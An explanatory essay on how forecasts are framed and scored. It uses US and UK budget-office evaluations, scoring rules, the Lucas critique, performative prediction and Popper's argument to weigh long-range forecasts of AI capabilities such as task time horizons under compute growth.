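# Forecasting methods as a standard for judging forecasts of AI capabilities and effects

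## What a forecast claims and how it is scored

Forecasting means using evidence about the past and present to make statements about the future that people can later compare with what happened. Weather services forecast rain, central banks forecast inflation, and budget offices forecast deficits. Researchers, companies and governments now also forecast which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given year, and how that will affect jobs and economic growth. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it is about. Many AI forecasts have long horizons, so someone who has to act on a forecast for 2040 must judge it before the outcome is known.

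Older fields of forecasting offer two tools for judging a claim sooner. A snapshot forecast describes what would happen if present policies and past patterns continued, which gives readers a baseline for judging bolder claims. A track record is the scored results of a forecaster's or a method's earlier forecasts, which give some grounds for deciding how far to trust the next one. To use either tool, a reader has to know exactly what a forecast claims, but forecasters use the basic terms loosely.

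### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Climate scientists distinguish forecasts from other descriptions of the future because nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as any description of the future and the path that leads there. A projection becomes a forecast, or prediction, when someone calls it the most likely projection. A scenario is a coherent and plausible description of one possible future, with no claim that it is likely. The World Bank's climate glossary adds that projections depend on assumptions about society, the economy and technology that may never come true.

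Many experts ignore these distinctions. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, draws a similar one between what will happen and what could happen under some conditions, but then uses "outlook" and "forecast" as synonyms for "scenario". The label on a forecast is therefore a poor guide to what kind of claim it makes, and it is safer to check whether the claim depends on an "if".

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds, and leaves open how likely the condition is. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen, weighting possible policy changes and other shocks by their probability. *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* (Faust and Leeper 2005) explains the difference with the example of a bus driver. A passenger asks how long the trip will take, and the driver answers that it takes 48 hours on average at 60 miles per hour, and 40 hours at 80, counting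 a small risk of a crash. Both statements may be accurate, but the passenger still doesn't know when the bus will arrive, because the driver hasn't said how fast she plans to drive. An unconditional forecast, such as "The trip usually takes 45 hours", would have answered the question.

The average also requires a set of weights. If the driver chose 60 on five trips out of eight and 80 on the other three, the average would be 5/8 × 48 + 3/8 × 40 = 45 hours. Faust and Leeper were criticizing central banks, which at first published inflation forecasts that assumed a constant interest rate, even though policymakers themselves did not claim that this path was plausible. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) still describes such forecasts as conditional on a path of future policy rates.

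The difference also affects how the forecasts are scored. If the bus averages 70 miles per hour and arrives after 44 hours, the unconditional forecast was off by an hour. The trip doesn't directly test either conditional forecast, because neither condition came about.

### From poll to snapshot forecast

An opinion poll measures how people would vote today. In *A poll is a snapshot, not a forecast* (The Monkey Cage, 2013), Andrew Gelman treats forecasting as a second stage, which combines polls with other information. Even an average of many polls only approximates the result of an election held that day, as Rothschild writes in *Combining forecasts for elections* (2015). To forecast the result on election day, a model also has to account for how past polls related to past results. For instance, early leads tend to shrink, and incumbents tend to do better in elections than in polls. Rothschild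 cites earlier work in which such corrections made forecasts more accurate.

Gelman later explained in *polling averages and political forecasts and what do you really think* (2024) what people assume when they skip the second stage. Reading today's polls as a forecast means assuming that the polls now, the polls just before the election, and the result will all be equal. Often they aren't. Jimmy Carter was 30 points ahead in 1976 and barely won, and Michael Dukakis had a large lead in 1988 and lost decisively. In July 2024 the FiveThirtyEight and Economist models started from almost identical poll averages, with the Republicans at 51.6% and 51.3% of the two-party vote. But FiveThirtyEight's model gave the Republicans about a 50% chance of winning the presidency, while the Economist's gave them about 75%. Gelman, who had helped to build both, attributes much of the gap to how far each model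 allowed opinion to swing before November.

A snapshot forecast is a conditional forecast that extends the idea of the poll over time. It projects what would follow if historical patterns and the policies in place on a given date continued. The US Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects the federal budget ten years ahead, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay unchanged and using trade policy as of November 20, 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes one of its main scenarios as setting the starting conditions and seeing where they lead, and adds that this is not a forecast, because policies will change.

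It assumes that policies will stay as they are and that historical patterns will continue. Either assumption can fail without the other. The first fails when a legislature raises a tax, while the second can fail even if no law changes. Gelman's own model of the 1992 election included a bonus for southern candidates, based on earlier elections, and so gave Bill Clinton an implausibly high chance of winning Texas. Voters had changed, although the election rules were the same. If a new tax law makes a forecast wrong, the error is little evidence of the forecast's quality, because the stated condition no longer holds. If a historical pattern breaks, the forecaster has made a mistake, because they claimed the pattern would continue.

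### Three meanings of "no change"

A forecaster who assumes that things will continue as they are still has to decide what stays constant. One option is the level, so that AI systems in 2035 can do what they can do today. Another is the growth rate. A third is the growth rate of inputs such as money or computing power, from which the forecaster derives the result. The choice hardly matters for a slow-moving quantity over one year, but over decades it can determine most of the forecast.

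Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a good example. Their quantity is the "time horizon" of AI systems (no relation to the horizon of a forecast): the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Over the same years the computing power that went into AI research and training, or compute, also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come out of experiments, and that experiments need compute. From this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional:

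future time-horizon growth = (past time-horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon does too. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 145,000-fold in ten years, but at half that growth rate it grows only about 380-fold.

In this model, assuming constant growth in the curve gives the same forecast as assuming constant growth in the inputs, as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Extending the curve puts month-long tasks in 2029, while following the projected compute puts them in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays them by seven years. These dates depend heavily on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits progress, which excludes the possibility that AI could speed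 up its own development through better software alone. Even without this model, a forecast that "the trend continues" is incomplete unless the forecaster specifies which trend.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, the AI testing organisation that introduced the time-horizon measure, notes that extrapolation far into the future is much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors such as the starting level. At a seven-month doubling time, a tenfold error in the starting level moves every later milestone by about 23 months. An error in the doubling time moves distant milestones more than near ones.

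### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only after its resolution, which means settling the outcome of the forecast question by criteria fixed in advance. (Meteorologists also use "resolution" to mean the ability of forecasts to sort events into groups with different frequencies.) Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. "Wide access" could mean access for thousands, millions or billions of people, and the growth of the internet makes the forecast come true in a different decade on each reading. The forecaster needed to choose a number in 1964, because more data about the internet can't show which reading is right.

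For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from stating something other than what they believed because it would score better. His solution was to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

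A line of algebra shows why honesty pays. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the unpredictability of the event, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second is a penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. Stating p therefore gives the best expected score, but it may not give the best chance of winning a prize based on that score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that if only the winner gets a reward, contestants who are slightly behind near the end do better to exaggerate their probabilities.

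Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain followed just 7% of the forecasts below 20%, so they could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their probabilities were too high. Good calibration alone isn't enough. A forecaster who always states the base rate, the past frequency of such events, will be well calibrated as long as the climate doesn't change, but the forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be wet.

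Nor does a low Brier score prove much by itself, because some questions are easy. Where it rains on one day in ten, always saying 10% scores 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, always saying 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.10 is worse than useless in the first place and very good in the second. The remedy is to compare the forecaster with a benchmark forecast, a simple rule such as "no change", "the trend continues" or the base rate:

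skill = 1 − (score / benchmark score)

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no gain over the simple rule, and a negative number means the rule did better. In the two climates above, a score of 0.10 gives skills of −0.11 and 0.60 respectively. Brier's paper includes an example with ten rain forecasts. Their score is 0.095 when halved to match the modern scale. It rained three times out of ten, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the skill is about 0.55.

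The formula also works for quantities such as prices or temperatures, with a measure of average error in place of the Brier score. The choice of benchmark then becomes important. For anything that has been growing exponentially, a forecaster can easily beat a benchmark of "no change" in the level by a wide margin, yet do worse than a simple extension of the trend. Comparisons between different sets of questions are even less reliable. MacKay concludes that they cannot be made fairly when the events have different frequencies.

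### Why one question says little

Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 30% to an event, and it happens. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and the lower score is better. The first forecaster may still have understood the situation better, because events with a true probability of 10% happen one time in ten. If 10% was exactly right, the first forecaster's expected score was 0.09 and the second's was 0.13, so the first did worse on this event only by chance.

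With more questions, the better forecaster is more likely to score higher. If both forecasters repeat their 10% and 30% forecasts on a series of independent events, each with a true probability of 10%, the second scores better only when more than 20% of the events happen. The chance of that is about 7% with ten questions and below one in a thousand with a hundred.

It takes more questions to tell apart forecasters who are closer in skill than these two. MacKay considers a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off, on events whose true probability is 50%, against an imaginary rival who knows the true probabilities. The error worsens the score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. Averaging over N questions divides the effect of luck by the square root of N. After 100 questions the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance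 of being ahead, and after 400 about 2%. MacKay once won his own department's World Cup contest by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, which he attributes to luck.

All of this requires the questions to be independent, and that is often where a long list of successes turns out to be short. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly needs 24 of them, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. Each election also produces results in 50 states, which looks like a way out. But the same polling error tends to affect many states at once. With N states, T elections, a correlation ρ between errors in the same election, and a variance σ² for a single call, the variance of the measured accuracy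 is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. If ρ is 0.5, the 50 states of one election carry about as much information as two independent ones. Fifty forecasts about AI in 2035 that all depend on how much compute companies buy would similarly carry far less information than fifty independent forecasts.

Forecasting tournaments get around the shortage by asking hundreds of questions that resolve within about a year. Nobody can do that with twenty-year forecasts, and both policies and patterns have time to change over such a long period. This leaves open whether the logic of the snapshot forecast and tests of a track record carry over to long-range forecasts of technology, and of AI in particular.

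## Budget forecasts that assume unchanged policy

Government budget offices publish snapshot forecasts every year and later check them in public, so budgets are a good test of the method. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes ten-year projections for the US Congress that assume current laws stay unchanged. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, makes the UK government's official forecasts, which run about five years ahead and assume that the government carries out its stated policies. Neither office expects its assumption to hold. In its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the OBR calls later changes of policy "the rule rather than the exception".

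### Why the forecasters hold policy fixed

The law in both countries requires budget forecasters to assume unchanged policy. *The baseline*, a section of the U.S. Code, defines the budget baseline as a projection "based on laws enacted through the applicable date". The main reason is that Congress needs something to measure new bills against. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes the baseline as the benchmark for evaluating proposed laws. CBO publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year.

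Guesses about Congress would spoil such a benchmark, because a bill would appear to cost less the more likely forecasters thought it was to pass. Suppose a tax cut will expire next year, and renewing it would reduce revenue by $400 billion compared with a current-law baseline. If the forecaster thinks renewal is 75% likely and lowers the baseline's projected revenue by $300 billion to allow for it, the same bill appears to cost only $100 billion, and letting the tax cut expire appears to raise $300 billion.

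*Baseline 101*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, also gives neutrality as a reason. CBO makes no policy recommendations, and a published probability that a tax cut will survive could easily become part of the debate over the cut.

The UK rule is stricter in one way, because the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the OBR to take account of relevant government policies but doesn't allow it to consider what any alternative policies would do. The OBR says on its website that the law would have to change before it could scrutinise and certify opposition parties' manifesto policies. Its Dutch counterpart, the CPB, does cost them. The OBR's central forecast also assumes that no shocks occur in either direction, and it takes future interest rates and energy prices from market expectations.

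"Current law" and "stated policy" are less simple than they sound. The Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline* explains that the US baseline lets temporary tax cuts expire on schedule but assumes that most spending programs created before 1997 continue past their expiry date if they cost more than $50 million a year. CBO does not assume that everything the administration does will stay the same, either. CBO (2007) told a committee chairman that it routinely has to forecast administrative actions, including possible regulations.

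For years, the UK's stated policy was that fuel duty would rise with inflation, but governments kept freezing it. The OBR estimated that the freeze in the spring 2024 budget alone reduced receipts for 2024-25 by about £3.1 billion. To judge later whether policy changed, a reader has to know whether the forecast assumed the stated rise or continued freezes.

### Scoring a forecast for 2025

The US fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025. CBO's assessment of its forecasts for that year mainly uses the June 2024 forecast in *An Update to the Budget and Economic Outlook* (2024), because CBO measured the cost of new bills against it. CBO (2026) published the assessment in January 2026.

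CBO first updates the old forecast for laws that Congress passed after June 2024. It adds the cost estimates made at the time, including those from the Joint Committee on Taxation for tax bills, and the extra interest on federal debt. CBO doesn't replace these estimates with each law's actual effects, so mistakes in them count toward its forecasting error. For instance, changes to student loans in a 2025 law saved $23 billion less than CBO had estimated, and CBO includes that difference in its error.

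It then compares the updated forecast with the outcome. Revenue was $334 billion above the forecast, an error of 6%, and spending was $121 billion above it, an error of 2%. These errors partly offset each other, so CBO's deficit forecast was $214 billion too high. That error equals 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average of 1.1% for forecasts of 1985 to 2024.

The update makes part of the test very easy. Discretionary spending is the part that Congress sets each year, for purposes such as defense, research and national parks. CBO replaces its original assumption about this funding with the amounts Congress later approved, so the test mostly covers how fast agencies spend the money. On that basis CBO was off by 0.2%. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that CBO could have predicted in June 2024 what Congress would decide to spend.

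Policy can change without a new law. From February 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs by administrative action, and revenue from customs duties was about two and a half times what CBO had projected.

| Revenue in fiscal 2025, $ billion | June 2024 forecast, updated for new laws | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duties | 76 | 195 | −119 |
| All other revenue | 4,824 | 5,040 | −216 |
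| Total | 4,900 | 5,235 | −334 |

(Rounding explains why the rows don't quite add up.)

CBO's average error on customs duties in earlier years was below 10%. This time it was 61%, and CBO attributes nearly all of the gap to the new tariffs. Excluding customs duties, the revenue error falls from $334 billion to $216 billion, and the deficit error from $214 billion to $95 billion.

Because policy changed, the $119 billion miss is poor evidence about CBO's skill. The largest single miss, however, $163 billion on individual income taxes, was an ordinary forecasting error. CBO had already adjusted for new tax laws, and it attributes the gap largely to faster growth in incomes and asset values than it had expected. At the end of the fiscal year, the companies in the S&P 500 stock index were worth 30% more than when CBO prepared its forecast.

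### Why the tariffs still count as an error

CBO's headline results nevertheless count the tariff gap among its errors, mostly for a practical reason. A new law comes with a cost estimate that CBO can add to the old forecast, but CBO says the effects of administrative changes can be hard to separate from everything else that moves the budget.

That is a weak argument in the case of tariffs. Customs duties have their own line in the budget, and CBO had published estimates of the tariffs' effects by November 2025. CBO has also excluded an administrative action before. When it scored its forecast for 2022, it left out the Biden administration's student loan forgiveness because of its "unusual size and nature". Tariffs that more than doubled customs revenue seem to qualify too. But forecasters who can choose exceptions after seeing the outcome have some control over their own score. For 2025,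 CBO printed the results with and without customs duties, which is better because readers can choose for themselves.

Even the second set of results reflects some policy changes. Tariffs also affect income and corporate taxes, and CBO's simple exclusion doesn't capture that. Administrative actions reduced net immigration, which probably lowered receipts from income and payroll taxes. The tax authorities let some Californians in disaster areas pay in October 2025, just after the fiscal year ended. The $216 billion is therefore only a rough measure of CBO's error on the things it tried to forecast.

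CBO updated its forecast in January 2025 using the tariffs in place on January 17, three days before Donald Trump took office, although he had campaigned on raising them. Under a long-standing agreement with the congressional budget committees, CBO ignores a change of this kind until the administration has taken a clear, official and public action that sets out the details, and a campaign promise doesn't meet that standard.

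The same rule that left too little tariff revenue in CBO's June 2024 forecast probably put too much in its February 2026 forecast. The later forecast used the trade policy of November 2025, when the new tariffs were in force, so CBO projected customs duties of $418 billion for 2026 and $402 billion for 2036. The Supreme Court then ruled against some of the tariffs, according to Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook*. CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* reports that changes in trade policy up to July 31, 2026 added $0.9 trillion to projected deficits for 2027 to 2036.

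### Splitting a £65 billion miss

The OBR goes further than CBO by dividing its errors by cause. In March 2024 it forecast that the UK government would borrow £87 billion in the fiscal year 2024-25, which began the following month, but the government borrowed £152 billion.

The OBR sorts such gaps into four categories. "Policy" covers measures that the government announced after the forecast, at their initial costing. "Economy" covers the effects of inflation, wages, interest rates and so on turning out different from the forecast. "Classification" covers items that statisticians moved into or out of the public sector. Whatever remains is a "fiscal forecasting difference". The split below adds up the amounts that the OBR lists for each kind of tax and spending.

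| £ billion above the March 2024 forecast | Spending | Receipts | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 26.0 | 1.3 | 24.7 |
| Economy | 17.8 | 19.5 | −1.7 |
| Classification | 1.2 | −0.9 | 2.1 |
| Forecasting | 19.4 | −20.4 | 39.8 |
| Total | 64.4 | −0.5 | 64.9 |

The policy row consists mainly of larger budgets for government departments, which the government announced in autumn 2024. The economy row is close to zero. Inflation was 2.4% instead of the 1.6% that the OBR had forecast, which raised interest payments on government debt. But wages also rose faster than expected, and the extra tax roughly offset the higher interest payments.

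In its summary, the OBR attributes the differences largely to the 2022 jump in energy prices and the government's responses to it. This doesn't fit the March 2024 forecast very well. Even if all the new spending was a response to energy prices, economy and policy together account for only £23 billion of the £65 billion by the OBR's own categories. When it made that forecast, the OBR also already knew about the jump in gas prices, which had happened two years earlier, but it misjudged how long the inflation would last.

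About three-fifths of the miss is in the last category. Corporation tax receipts were £9 billion lower than the economy and later policy changes would explain, mostly because of small companies, and income tax from people who file their own returns also fell short. On the spending side, the OBR underestimated central government grants by £5 billion and overestimated how far departments would underspend their investment budgets. This category is a remainder, so it also contains policy costings that turned out wrong and anything else the OBR couldn't assign to another category. But it is the evaluation's closest measure of the OBR's own mistakes, and it is larger than the effect of policy.

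The categories also overlap more than the table shows. Ministers raised departments' budgets partly because unexpected inflation had reduced what the money could buy, but the OBR counts the increase as policy. Subtracting every policy change from a forecaster's error can therefore be too generous, since some of those changes are reactions to things the forecaster failed to predict.

A borrowing forecast can also be nearly right because its errors offset each other. The OBR's central scenario of July 2020 came fairly close to actual borrowing in 2024-25, and closer than the average of outside forecasters. But spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario, and receipts were £180 billion higher. Consumer prices had risen by 24% since 2019-20, compared with 8% in the scenario, which raised both spending and receipts. Someone who scored only the borrowing figure would have missed the large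 error on inflation.

### Errors at one, five and ten years

CBO (2023) compared its spending forecasts since 1984 with actual spending, both with and without adding the estimated effects of later laws. The table shows the average error, ignoring direction, as a percentage of actual spending. The "budget year" usually begins several months after the forecast. The sixth and eleventh years are five and ten years after the year of the forecast, which counts as the first.

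| Average absolute error, % | Budget year | Sixth year | Eleventh year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory spending | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| – Social Security (pensions) | 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| – Medicare (health care, mostly for people over 65) | 3.5 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| – Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes) | 3.8 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
| Discretionary spending | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Net interest | 8.9 | 58.1 | 106.4 |

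Mandatory spending follows from standing rules about who is entitled to what. CBO's ten-year forecasts of the total look more accurate than its forecasts for the two health programs because it tended to underestimate spending on the other mandatory programs, which offset part of its overestimates for health care.

The errors in every row grow with the horizon, but the differences between rows are more striking. CBO forecasts pensions ten years ahead more accurately than it forecasts interest payments for the next year. Few people join or leave the pension rolls in any one year, so most of the error comes from the yearly adjustment for inflation. Interest payments depend on the size of the debt and on market interest rates. In March 2011 CBO expected the rate on ten-year government bonds to average 4.8% through 2021, but it averaged 2.1%. CBO's forecast for net interest in 2021, adjusted for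 later laws, was more than $940 billion, but the government paid about $350 billion. A statement such as "ten-year forecasts are off by a tenth" would therefore mean little without the name of the quantity being forecast.

The health programs show how a snapshot forecast can fail on its second assumption, that historical patterns continue. In the early 1990s CBO expected Medicaid spending to keep growing as fast as it had in the previous decade. In 1994 growth slowed abruptly, partly because of legislation and partly because a strong economy kept people off the program. CBO lowered its forecasts, but growth then slowed even more than CBO had expected. Medicare spending growth slowed from 1996 to 2002, and CBO took several years to recognize that this was more than a temporary dip. Assuming that the trend continues is a clear rule only while there is one obvious trend. When growth changes,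 the forecaster has to decide whether recent years are noise or a new pattern, and the error from a wrong choice compounds over a decade.

An earlier review by CBO found that its deficit forecasts were off by an average of 1% of GDP for the budget year and 2% for the sixth year. The errors for federal debt were larger, at 1.7% and 7.1%, because each year's error in the deficit adds to the debt. Budget-year errors were much larger for forecasts that CBO made near the start of a recession, mostly because it overestimated revenue. CBO (2024), which extends the review to 2023, also found that longer-term forecasts were less accurate.

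Averages over many years also hide how much the errors vary from year to year. CBO's deficit error was only 0.7% of GDP for 2025, but it was 3.9% for 2023.

### Forecasters who do guess the policy

Unlike CBO, private forecasters do not have to assume that current law will stay in place. This difference mattered because parts of a 2017 tax cut were due to expire at the end of 2025. CBO's forecasts assumed that they would expire. The Concord Coalition thought that Congress would "most likely extend them", and outside forecasters gave an extension some probability. Congress extended most of them in 2025.

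To make the forecasts comparable, CBO worked out how much the assumption affected its February 2024 figures. Higher tax rates would reduce output by leading people to work a little less, but the extra revenue would raise output by reducing government borrowing and so increasing private investment. These effects roughly cancelled, so the assumption barely changed GDP. Readers could therefore compare CBO's GDP forecast with the private ones almost directly, but not its tax revenue forecast, which depends heavily on the assumption.

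If Congress renews the hypothetical tax cut from earlier, the current-law forecast of revenue is $400 billion too high, and the forecast that gave renewal a 75% chance is $100 billion too high. Once the scorer subtracts the $400 billion cost of renewal from the current-law forecast, its error disappears, provided the costing was right. If Congress lets the tax cut expire, the current-law forecast is exactly right and the other is $300 billion too low. These scores don't measure who understands the economy better, because the forecasters disagreed only about what Congress would do.

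Which forecast is better depends on what someone wants to know. In 2024, a bond investor who wanted to know how much the government would borrow needed a forecast that allowed for an extension. A member of Congress deciding whether to vote for the extension needed the forecast without it. CBO's figures would have been a bad guide for the investor, even if every economic judgment in them was right.

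It is less clear how much guessing future policy helps in practice. The OBR compares its forecasts with the average of outside forecasters, who can assume whatever policy they like. Borrowing in 2024-25 came to 5.2% of GDP. One year ahead, the outsiders' average was 3.4% and the OBR's forecast was 3.0%. Two years ahead, the figures were 2.7% and 2.9%. One fiscal year is weak evidence, but the outsiders, though free to guess policy, were only slightly closer one year ahead and were slightly further off two years ahead.

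### What makes the scoring possible

These checks depend on forecasters routinely recording their assumptions. In its February 2026 report, CBO gives exact dates for its other assumptions as well as for trade policy: December 3, 2025, for economic developments and January 14, 2026, for the laws behind the budget projections. Anyone can use this record to check whether the forecast included a particular tariff or tax. Otherwise, a forecaster whose prediction failed could always say that policy had changed.

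The list alone would only show that a condition had failed. Judging the rest of the forecast also requires estimating the effect of each departure from the assumed policy, preferably before the outcome is known. Congress requires CBO to produce a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so those estimates already exist when the forecast is scored. Where there is no such routine, as with tariffs and student loan forgiveness, the score depends on decisions that CBO makes afterwards.

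The reviews also need many forecasts to score, and even CBO has few at long horizons. It first published forecasts reaching ten years beyond the current year in time for its spring 1996 baseline, so its 2023 review could score only 16 of them. CBO had overestimated total spending in all 16, and by more than 10% in over half. This is weaker evidence of bias than 16 independent tests would be, because the forecasts overlap and their errors were heavily influenced by large overestimates of interest payments during a period when interest rates generally fell. The 25 years from the first forecast to the last outcome have room for only two ten-year forecasts that don't overlap.

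## When it is legitimate to hold policy and history fixed

CBO and the OBR hold policy fixed because the law requires them to. AI forecasters have no such requirement, so they need another reason to assume that governments won't intervene or that past growth will continue. Economists and philosophers had found several ways for such assumptions to fail long before anyone used them to forecast AI.

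### Patterns that depend on policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that a model can forecast the economy well for years and still be useless for predicting what a new policy would do. The large forecasting models of the time had the form

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, economists put each of them into the model and left θ the same. But θ describes how people behave, and their behavior depends partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy that people understand changes their expectations, and therefore θ. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

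Lucas's best-known example is inflation. The models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's own model, a firm sees the price of its product rise but can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces a little more. Across the economy this gives

output above trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

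Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above trend, and an economist with data on many such years will find a stable relation. If the government now aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, and the gain disappears. A more erratic policy also makes k itself smaller, because firms respond less to a higher price when they know the general price level swings a lot.

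The resulting errors can be large. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect business investment by treating every change as permanent. But a tax credit meant to fight a recession works because firms expect it to end and invest while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Switching it on raised investment about 4.5 times as much as it would appear to if the credit were assumed to be permanent, though he thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller with a more realistic delay in investment.

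Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, because forecasters kept re-estimating them and so followed slow changes in the parameters θ. But he argued that this success was no evidence about the effects of a different policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) note that the problem arises when people can observe the change in how policymakers behave. Lucas expected economists to produce good estimates for stable policy rules that everyone understands. A good track record under one policy therefore supports a forecast that assumes the same policy, but provides little evidence for a forecast that assumes another.

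This problem affects some patterns in AI forecasts more than others. How much a model improves with ten times more compute depends mainly on engineering, which a new law would not change much, but how fast companies buy compute depends on what they and their investors expect. If companies expected a limit on large training runs from 2030, they might rush to finish theirs in 2029, just as firms invest early while a tax credit lasts. A forecaster who extended the spending trend would miss both the rush and the limit.

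### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People react to forecasts as well as to policies. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it was about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give present-day examples of predictions that become more or less likely to come true when acted on. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there, and the road becomes busy.

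Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a published forecast can change the outcome and still come true, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year. Let q be the forecast and R(q) the outcome after people read it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecaster needs a q for which R(q) = q. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if R has no jumps, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

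Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a simple model in which a very confident forecast keeps some voters at home and pulls the chance of winning toward 50%:

R(q) = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.9, where w = 4(q − 0.5)²

In this model, publishing 90% lowers the candidate's chance to 64%. Publishing 78% makes it 78%.

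The forecaster has to know how voters will react to find that number, including how far they will believe the forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that a correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster finding it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a more general model of markets there may be no statistically correct public forecast at all, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), however, explains how to find predictors that influence social outcomes and still predict them, without assuming that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions.

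The direction of the reaction depends on whether people follow the crowd or avoid it. Palacio-Vera's examples are bank runs, where people follow the crowd, and traffic jams, where they avoid it. A forecast of rapid AI progress could cause both kinds of reaction. Investors who believe it may spend more, which would speed up progress, while a government that believes it may decide to slow progress down.

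A track record is also harder to interpret when the forecaster can influence the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting predictions to the world as it is, from steering, which means pushing the world toward something easier to predict. A company that announces a product for next June and then hires enough engineers to meet the date has made an accurate forecast by steering. That accuracy is poor evidence that the company can forecast what its competitors or its government will do.

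### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a more basic objection to long-range forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history as far as it depends on new knowledge.

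Popper explicitly allowed social predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, which is roughly what a conditional forecast is. But AI progress consists largely of new knowledge, so his argument seems to apply fully to AI forecasts.

One reply is that the rate of progress may be predictable even when its content isn't. An insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, nobody in 2019 could have described the training methods of 2025 in usable detail, yet between those years the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete doubled at a fairly steady pace. A rate can be steady because many separate discoveries contribute to it, or because the money and compute behind the research grow steadily. The reply is weaker where progress depends on one or two breakthroughs, because there are too few for differences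 in their timing to average out.

Even a predictable rate gives a date only after someone decides which value counts as reaching the milestone. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, ran into this problem with its "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear what task length corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite length does.

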